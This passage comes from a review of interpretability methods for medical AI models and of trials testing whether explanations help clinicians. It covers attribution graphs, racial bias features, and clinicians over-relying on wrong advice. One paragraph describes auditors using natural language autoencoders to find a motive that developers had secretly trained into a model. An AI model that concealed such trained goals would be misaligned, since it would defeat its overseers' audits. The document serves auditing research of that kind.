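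Abdulaal and colleagues describe the system as verifiably faithful to the image network. That is reasonable for the list of active features, apart from the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But a language model wrote each feature's label from the reports of the images that activated it most, and a language model also writes the final report. A radiologist could trace the word "pacemaker" back to a feature and still not know whether the feature responds to the pacemaker or to something else that patients with pacemakers have in common.

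Researchers can also improve reports by editing features they don't understand. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) switched off one feature at a time in three report-drafting models and counted the errors in the new reports. It then suppressed the features that had caused errors and doubled the ones that had prevented them. A combined quality score rose from 31.5 to 33.2, from 33.3 to 35.7 and from 25.0 to 29.2 out of 100. These gains are modest and were scored automatically, but they required no retraining. Because the method chose features by their measured effects rather than their labels, it is better evidence that people can control these models than explain them.

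### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how a model got from one active feature to another, which a list of the features doesn't show. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

The researchers first built a replacement model with 30 million features. Its components, called transcoders, imitate steps in the original model's calculation, so researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes the activity at one point in the network. For each prompt, the researchers copied the original model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens, and added "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.

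With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes in applying the method to a model that also reads images. Software deletes the weak connections, and people group related features and name the groups.

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed features in the original model and observed how the output changed. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

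### A pregnant patient with high blood pressure

The same study includes a medical case in which a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. When asked which one other symptom to check for, Claude answered "visual disturbances".

The question is a good one because these findings suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy in which disturbed vision is a warning sign. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the model. In the graph, pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. The preeclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual problems and protein in the urine. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable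 alternative diagnosis, were also active.

The connections in the graph ran from the words of the prompt through a diagnosis to "visual disturbances". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) explains that they would have run straight from the prompt to the answer if the model had merely matched words. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the features for its signs switched off and the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder disease. This is much stronger evidence than the model's own written explanation.

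Another case in the study was less clear. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain because, it wrote, this would point to an acute heart problem. In the graph, features for blocked coronary arteries supported that answer, but they received only weak input from any of the man's symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had weighed the two diagnoses or had been influenced by one of them being immediately life-threatening.

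The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. The medical prompts were also textbook cases with one obvious diagnosis, and the researchers warn against treating these results as a reason to trust a model's medical answers without an expert.

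### Race and gender in clinical models

Researchers have also looked for patients' demographics inside language models. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers. Overwriting the activity there could change the patients in generated case descriptions and the predicted risk of depression. Information about race was more spread out and harder to change. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) also found information about race and ethnicity distributed across many features in three open models.

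*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) searched two of Google's Gemma 2 models for features that predicted whether a hospital patient was Black. The most predictive feature in each model responded to "African American", as expected, but also to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Only 4.3% of the hospital notes mentioned race.

Raising this feature increased the share of patients the models classified as at risk of becoming belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising features for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. None of the models' reasoning mentioned race. The experiment shows a harmful association, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and arrests, and those associations could raise the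 predicted risk of violence.

Switching off the features reduced stereotyping in a simple task. Of the patients with cocaine abuse that the smaller model made up, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. But in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a hospital note, switching off all the features related to race moved the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race narrowed the racial gap in four of the five tests but overcorrected in the fifth. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is entangled with clinical information in realistic notes, so removing one would damage the other.

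### Image generators

Similar methods work to some extent on models that generate images. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) shows that changing features inside Stable Diffusion, a general-purpose image generator, reliably changes the picture. A diffusion model's features also have to make sense from one denoising step to the next, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) adapts the autoencoder to that requirement.

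Abdulaal and colleagues took features from a network that reads X-rays and used a separate diffusion model to draw what they represent. Adding the "pacemaker" feature produced an image of the patient's chest with a pacemaker, and removing the feature removed the device. These images are a good check on a feature's label, but they don't explain how the diffusion model works, because the features came from the other network. Being able to add a pacemaker also doesn't explain why a reconstructed scan contains a particular shadow.

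### Gaps that better tools may close

**Activity outside the dictionary.** Error nodes show how much of a calculation a graph fails to cover, but nobody can interpret them. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended rebuilt activity, which lacks this uncovered part, into a radiology model, the model's reports became sharply worse once the rebuilt version made up a quarter of the mixture. They avoided this by adding only the change due to their edits, as in the chest tube example, but that works around the gap without explaining it. Larger and better dictionaries should shrink the gap. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), the best autoencoder accounted for 94% of the variation in an image model's activity, and ten features recovered about 88% of its performance on later tasks.

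A feature's label depends on which examples the labeller is given. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature described in a public database as "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. Relabelling features with medical text helps. But for MAIRA-2, Bouzid and colleagues gave the labelling model only text because they didn't trust it to read X-rays, so a visual feature's label may describe only the words that tend to accompany it.

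*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) both automate some of the labour, namely grouping and naming features, but the second method ignores each feature's position in the network and the prompt.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that does not need a fixed dictionary. One copy of a language model turns a piece of internal activity into a short text, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from that text alone. Training rewards text that allows an accurate reconstruction. In one test, investigators had to discover a motive that developers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% without it.

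But the texts can be wrong. One described a phrase about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. A doctor could catch that error by rereading the prompt, but a false statement about the model's reasoning would be much harder to catch. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. The tool also generates hundreds of tokens for every piece of activity it processes, so running it over a long record would take a lot of compute.

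**Attention.** The 2025 graphs took the attention patterns as given, so they couldn't show why the model drew on one part of the prompt and not another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since extended the graphs with a method for explaining these patterns.

### Several explanations for one answer

Even a successful experiment may have found only one of several possible explanations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested three small models on two-step questions, such as one that requires working out "Simba" to reach the answer "Scar". Overwriting 12 selected neurons per question with their values from the first step made the models favour the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

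He then tried all 4,096 combinations of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it. In those cases, a researcher who found one group and called it the only cause would have been wrong. The same 12 neurons also affected the answer when the question was reworded, but they had much weaker effects on other questions, so an explanation based on one prompt may not apply to the next patient.

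Another of his experiments shows that a common test, switching neurons off, can't establish by itself what they store. Switching off 12 neurons greatly reduced a model's confidence in the capitals of countries, and switching off random neurons didn't. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from a different capital question had almost no effect. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed for any question in that format, rather than facts about particular capitals. Anyone who claims to have found the "pneumothorax" part of a model should run the same check with another patient's values.

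Analysts' choices add to the problem. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent people using the same software would write the same account for the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires. He searched GPT-2 small, an old and simple language model, for the circuit (the subset of the network's connections) that accounts for its behaviour on one grammatical task. He varied seven settings, using only options from published work, and converted each circuit into a standard statement.

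The two statements differed in 73% of the pairs of analyses. The most common statement attributed the behaviour mainly to the early layers, and the next most common to the late layers. Half of the pairs of circuits shared 4% or less of their connections. Standardising the most influential setting still left 59% of pairs in disagreement. The circuits agreed more often than random circuits of the same size, so they weren't meaningless. The study also covers only one model and one task. But a hospital shouldn't accept a circuit as documentation unless the vendor shows that other reasonable settings give the same result.

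Some of this comes from the networks themselves, not from flaws in the methods. If either of two groups of neurons is enough to produce an answer, a correct account has to mention both, just as a penicillin allergy recorded in two notes has two sources. Better searches could find such backups. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in networks small enough to check every candidate, several incompatible explanations still passed the field's usual tests. More powerful tools can't resolve that conflict, so researchers would have to agree on stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation.

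### Chance, length and access

No tool can find a reason for a random draw. In the earlier example, where "a" had a 40% chance of following "There is", an attribution graph might show what raised the probability to 40%, but not why the software drew "a", because nothing about the patient determined the draw. A hospital could store the random numbers to reproduce the draft, but that wouldn't give a medical reason for choosing "a".

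The size of a complete account is another limit. Lindsey and colleagues think that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Each of their graphs explains a single token, and a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand it. Even if only 20 important words in a report needed explaining, understanding their graphs would take 20 to 40 hours. Automation may cut that time, but there would still be as much to read.

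All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, and most also need the ability to change it. Public tools can draw attribution graphs for selected models, but a hospital that buys a closed product can't use them on it, for commercial rather than scientific reasons. Testing an open model instead is not an adequate substitute. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared three radiology models, the features that improved reports were similar across models, but those linked to errors were specific to each one.

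### What a hospital could use

A hospital with a research team and an open-weight model could look for a bias it already suspects, such as racial bias. The team can find the features that predict race and read the passages in the hospital's own notes that activate them. If a feature responds to both "African American" and "cocaine", the team has a specific association to test. It can then change the patient's race in real records and check whether the model's advice changes.

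Reading the notes a model was trained on is no substitute for examining the model itself. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) tested a model trained on hospital notes and found that 65.6% of its significant associations with race and gender contradicted the patterns in those notes.

If the team finds a bias, it should try a plain instruction before editing the model, then repeat the measurement. Instructions worked better than editing in Ahsan and Wallace's realistic tests. Editing may still help in some systems. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that adjusting internal activity reduced, but didn't eliminate, errors caused by irrelevant features in clinical classification. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that a model is safe, because Lindsey and colleagues think their method is quite likely to miss an important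 problem.

A hospital can't yet get a full explanation for a single sentence in a generated report. Suppose MAIRA-2 writes "There is a small left pleural effusion", meaning fluid around the lung. The model has a well-labelled feature for effusions, and raising it has added an effusion to a report that originally ruled one out. Engineers could lower the feature, and if the sentence disappears, it probably depended on that feature. But MAIRA-2 can also receive the patient's previous report and the reason for the scan, and the feature could have responded to either of those instead of the X-ray. Swapping in another patient's X-ray and rerunning the model would be a quicker way to check whether the sentence depended on the image.

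## Testing whether explanations help clinicians

Even after a hospital has checked that an explanation is faithful to its model, it needs experiments with people to learn how doctors will use it. A faithful explanation may not change their decisions, and a convincing one may lead to overreliance, which means accepting a system's advice when it is wrong.

### A fair test

Researchers should randomly assign clinicians to work in one of four ways:

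- without AI
- with the AI's advice alone
- with the advice and its explanation
- with the advice and a sham explanation, which looks like the real one but comes from somewhere else, such as a heat map made for another patient.

Leaving out the group that receives advice alone makes explanations look more helpful than they are. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time unaided, 78% with unexplained advice and 80% with explained advice. A study that compared only explained advice with no AI would find a gain of five percentage points, of which the explanation contributed only two. A sham explanation, such as a heat map from the wrong patient, serves as a placebo. If doctors follow the advice as often with the sham as with the real heat map, they are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

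The test has to include cases where the AI is wrong, and researchers have to report the results for those cases separately. Suppose doctors answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Without an explanation, the doctors accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. With an explanation, they accept 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice.

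| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right (80 patients) | 68 | 76 |
| Correct when the AI is wrong (20 patients) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct overall | 78% | 80% |

The doctors' overall accuracy rises by two percentage points, but their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong falls from 50% to 20%. They are now exactly as accurate as the AI alone, so having them check its output does not improve accuracy.

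The overall result also depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of cases where it is right, a is the share of right advice that doctors accept and w is the share of wrong advice they accept, then:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

In this example, the explanation raises accuracy only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time. At a new hospital where the AI is right for about 60% of patients, doctors would be 71% accurate without the explanation and 65% accurate with it. Researchers often include more AI errors in their experiments than a hospital would have, because otherwise each doctor would see only one or two. A hospital should therefore put its own value of p into the formula rather than rely on the overall accuracy in the experiment.

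*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In the example above, testing only such cases would show accuracy rising from 85% to 95% but would not detect the overreliance.

### Trust is easier to raise than accuracy

Few studies come close to this design. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had 10 clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies low-risk for bias, partly because they automatically rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians high-risk.

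Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. More trust is beneficial only if the AI is reliable enough to justify it. Only six studies tested safety explicitly, for example by counting how often clinicians accepted wrong advice. Explanations helped in two of the six, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in one.

The results for diagnostic decisions look better, with a positive effect in 23 of 34 studies, but this count overstates what explanations achieved. Ud Din and colleagues give the example of a study of neurosurgeons in which almost all of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, before the surgeons saw any explanation.

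Clinicians' own reports are a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In one study covered by *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025), 27 ophthalmologists often understood explanations less well than they thought. Across the survey's 31 evaluations of clinical decision support, explanations generally raised trust and confidence but often increased mental effort too. More than 80% of those evaluations used post hoc methods, so there is little evidence about how clinicians use inherently explainable models.

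### Heat maps

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to each grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the decisions that surgeons changed in response to the explanations were wrong.

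This may be because the surgeons had little room to improve. The model was 88.0% accurate, so anyone who copied its grades would have done about as well as the surgeons. To do much better, the surgeons had to catch its mistakes, and the heat maps evidently gave them little help with that. A badly chosen heat-map method is a less likely reason, because Jin and Fatehi, the joint first authors, describe choosing it from 16 candidates by testing how truthfully each explained the model.

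*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from two randomised experiments. Everyone received the same AI scores, and half also saw heat maps. Siemens factory workers checked photographs of electronic products for defects. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on defective and on faultless products) was 88.6% with scores alone and 96.3% with heat maps added.

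In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 79.1% to 83.8%. Both groups detected 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms. Judging from these averages, accuracy on X-rays without lesions rose from about 68% to 77%, which would spare many patients an unnecessary scan.

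However, the radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions than those without (50.8% against 57.7%), but followed more of its right ones (82.1% against 72.4%). This is a milder form of the trade-off in the worked example. At these rates, heat maps would raise overall accuracy if the AI was right more than about 42% of the time, so the gain would outweigh the loss for most usable products. A hospital might still object if the extra errors were missed cancers.

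Doctors may pay less attention to heat maps on a busy ward than in an experiment. A review by Ud Din and colleagues describes a live deployment during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which 45 emergency physicians received an accurate model's predictions on chest X-rays, along with Grad-CAM heat maps. The physicians did not change their diagnoses. Because they received both together, we can't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the predictions. Another deployment in the review, for grading narrowed neck arteries at three centres, did improve diagnosis.

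### Heat maps when the model is biased

Defenders of explanations hope they will help doctors notice when a model has learned something absurd. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays and judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI and six with it, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians also received heat maps.

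In three of the six AI cases, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in these patients.

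The clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of help added or took away.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of accuracy (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The experiment therefore can't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

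These heat maps pointed to the shortcut, but a clinician with three cases had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and discount the prediction. Developers who audit many maps together, as DeGrave and colleagues did, have a much easier task.

Better heat map algorithms might not solve this problem. Ud Din and colleagues cite a mammography experiment with 92 radiologists in which hand-designed heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce overreliance on wrong suggestions. In an eye-tracking study they also cite, physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, the clinicians became less accurate as the explanations became more detailed.

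### Similar cases and opposing arguments

Both of the positive safety tests in the review came from Federico Cabitza's group, which designed explanations to make doctors compare possibilities. In one test, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the other, 10 clinicians saw the evidence for and against a diagnosis, which made them more accurate and better at judging when to trust the advice. These results are encouraging, but the two tests had only 26 participants in total.

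Ud Din and colleagues think the strongest evidence for explanations by example comes from Mertes and colleagues' experiment with counterfactual X-rays. Its 118 participants preferred the counterfactuals to LIME and another highlighting method, and rated them higher for trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and their ratings are weak evidence about whether the counterfactuals would help a radiologist catch more errors.

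A 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues seems to conflict with this finding. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in that study were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice with local explanations, based on features of the patient's X-ray, than with global ones, based on prototypes. The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. The two findings may be compatible, because a prototype of a disease is less specific than a past case chosen for its resemblance to the patient. Both types of explanation in Prinster's study came with advice, so the result shows which type works better but not whether either improves on the advice alone.

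### Explanations of treatment and referral advice

When an AI uses patient records, the explanation is usually a list of inputs with scores, like those SHAP produces. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctors saw no suggestion, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

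The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, compared with what doctors prescribed unaided. When an explanation was added, the shift was 85 ml an hour. Doctors' ratings of the explanations' usefulness were unrelated to whether they followed the explained advice. Because nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients, the experiment measured how much the AI influenced doctors' prescriptions, not whether the doses were accurate.

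Nagendran and colleagues give several possible reasons for the result. The suggested dose may already have persuaded everyone who was open to it. The list may have been too basic, or doctors may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring it. Some doctors also commented that the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 cases with those of an expert panel. The clinicians' average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with the dose and its explanation. The further reduction from adding the explanation was not significant. Junior clinicians benefited most, while senior clinicians became more confident but hardly more accurate.

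He and colleagues also ran a sham test on 10 cases. They shuffled the inputs and their scores to make faulty explanations and didn't tell the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in places reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians were therefore responding to the content of the explanations, but a bad explanation could reduce the benefit of good advice. The measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it doesn't show how much accuracy fell.

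This sham mainly tested whether clinicians notice implausible explanations, because experts had checked that the faulty ones made no medical sense. He and colleagues had also adjusted the real explanations to agree with medical knowledge, for example by discouraging scores in which rising blood sugar lowered the insulin dose. Such an adjustment could have hidden the asthma pattern in the pneumonia model. A more demanding sham would use a medically sensible explanation from a different model, because clinicians couldn't reject it just for looking strange.

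Inherently explainable models have had less testing. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants judged how urgently patients needed to see a specialist. Those who used an inherently explainable model exaggerated the urgency less than those without AI, and they found the model more helpful than a black box. But participants using AI did worse than the AI alone.

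### Explanations written by language models

A language model can generate fluent explanations for its advice, which might help doctors check the advice or just persuade them to accept it. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

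*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test, in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI images. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with its chain of thought.

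Radiologists who saw the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five produced no significant improvement over working without AI.

Some of the 7.2 points probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't, so the groups were not judging the same answers. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a statistical analysis that adjusted for this difference. But it had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that limiting the analysis to those cases leaves out others where the AI's help made a larger difference.

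They also suggest that the chain of thought helped radiologists catch errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list, not with the plain output. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the top diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time, but followed the wrong diagnosis only 30.4% of the time with a chain of thought and 30.6% with the plain output.

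The list's failure is surprising because listing several diagnoses resembles the way doctors normally weigh them. Spitzer and colleagues think five named options can look like a complete set, so doctors stop considering anything else. If so, showing alternatives isn't enough to make doctors compare them.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that displaying a chain of thought makes a model seem like a competent reasoner, which encourages people to defer to it. They would discourage asking models to give users reasons at all. The radiologists in Spitzer's study didn't follow wrong diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning. This is some evidence against the worry, at least for radiologists judging a model that was often wrong.

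Citations also help physicians in some cases and mislead them in others. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

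When the model was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians adopted the model's answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34.0% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their answer 34.8% of the time if they thought a source supported the model's answer and 92.0% if they didn't. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

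Physicians had good reason to pay attention to sources, because the model was right far more often when they judged that a source supported its answer. Sources were a problem in the minority of cases where one appeared to support a wrong answer. The experiment doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, since nobody saw the answers without them, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

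The layout of an explanation may matter less than its content. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, showed 22 doctors the same kind of advice with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format affected the doctors' trust, speed and mental effort, but not their accuracy. However, the doctors chose from only three options and were right more than 95% of the time, so there was little room for any format to improve accuracy.

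### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from study design. Explanations look useful when a study compares explained AI with no AI. They have little to add when a study tests them only after doctors have seen accurate advice. The table therefore includes only comparisons between explained and unexplained advice. Its last row comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

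| Experiment | Followed right advice, without and with explanation | Overruled wrong advice, without and with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues, factory workers | 93.5%, 98.6% | 86.4%, 96.9% |
| Senoner and colleagues, radiologists | 72.4%, 82.1% | 57.7%, 50.8% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, chain of thought | 90.1%, 90.8% | 69.4%, 69.6% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, written explanations | 62.5%, 89.2% | 27.5%, 47.5% |

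The row for Spitzer and colleagues covers cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both right or both wrong. In the LSAT row, the figures for wrong advice are the share of questions people still answered correctly.

Explanations helped people handle both right and wrong advice in the factory and on the LSAT. In both settings, people had what they needed to check the explanation. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product, so they could see whether a part was missing at the highlighted spot. An LSAT question contains the whole argument the reader has to judge. A radiologist who sees a highlighted patch of lung has no such reference, and may not be able to tell a small lesion from overlapping blood vessels. This difference plausibly explains the pattern, but no experiment in the table tested it directly.

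The effect of explanations also depends on the clinician's experience. Junior clinicians gained most from the insulin explanations, and Kraft and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues with a similar result. The faulty insulin explanations also harmed junior clinicians most. Clinicians who know less have more to learn from a good explanation and are less able to recognise a bad one.

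*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they were trained in how AI works. Training might still help, but it isn't enough on its own, and neither is being able to ask for explanations. In another trial the paper describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

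Making people stop and think seems more promising. Kraft and colleagues cite research in which users often accepted wrong suggestions unless the software forced them to deliberate. In their own study, eight professionals marked brief interruptions of sleep on overnight recordings. When they used the AI to review their finished work, their median performance on individual events was about 30% better with a transparent version than with a black box. It also took longer, and most of them preferred having the AI's help from the start.

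That study was small, and its transparent version showed the AI's confidence and decision threshold as well as attributions, so we can't tell which of them helped. The researchers also judged performance against the same clinical standard they had used to train the AI, which favors people who agree with the AI.

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days. Ud Din and colleagues found no imaging study that examined whether clinicians learn over time when to trust an explanation, or whether they stop reading it. The studies also didn't measure patient outcomes. Trials of AI itself show that such research is possible. Sánchez describes a Swedish mammography trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 without increasing the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings. A similar trial could give every radiologist the same AI and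 show its explanations to only half of them.
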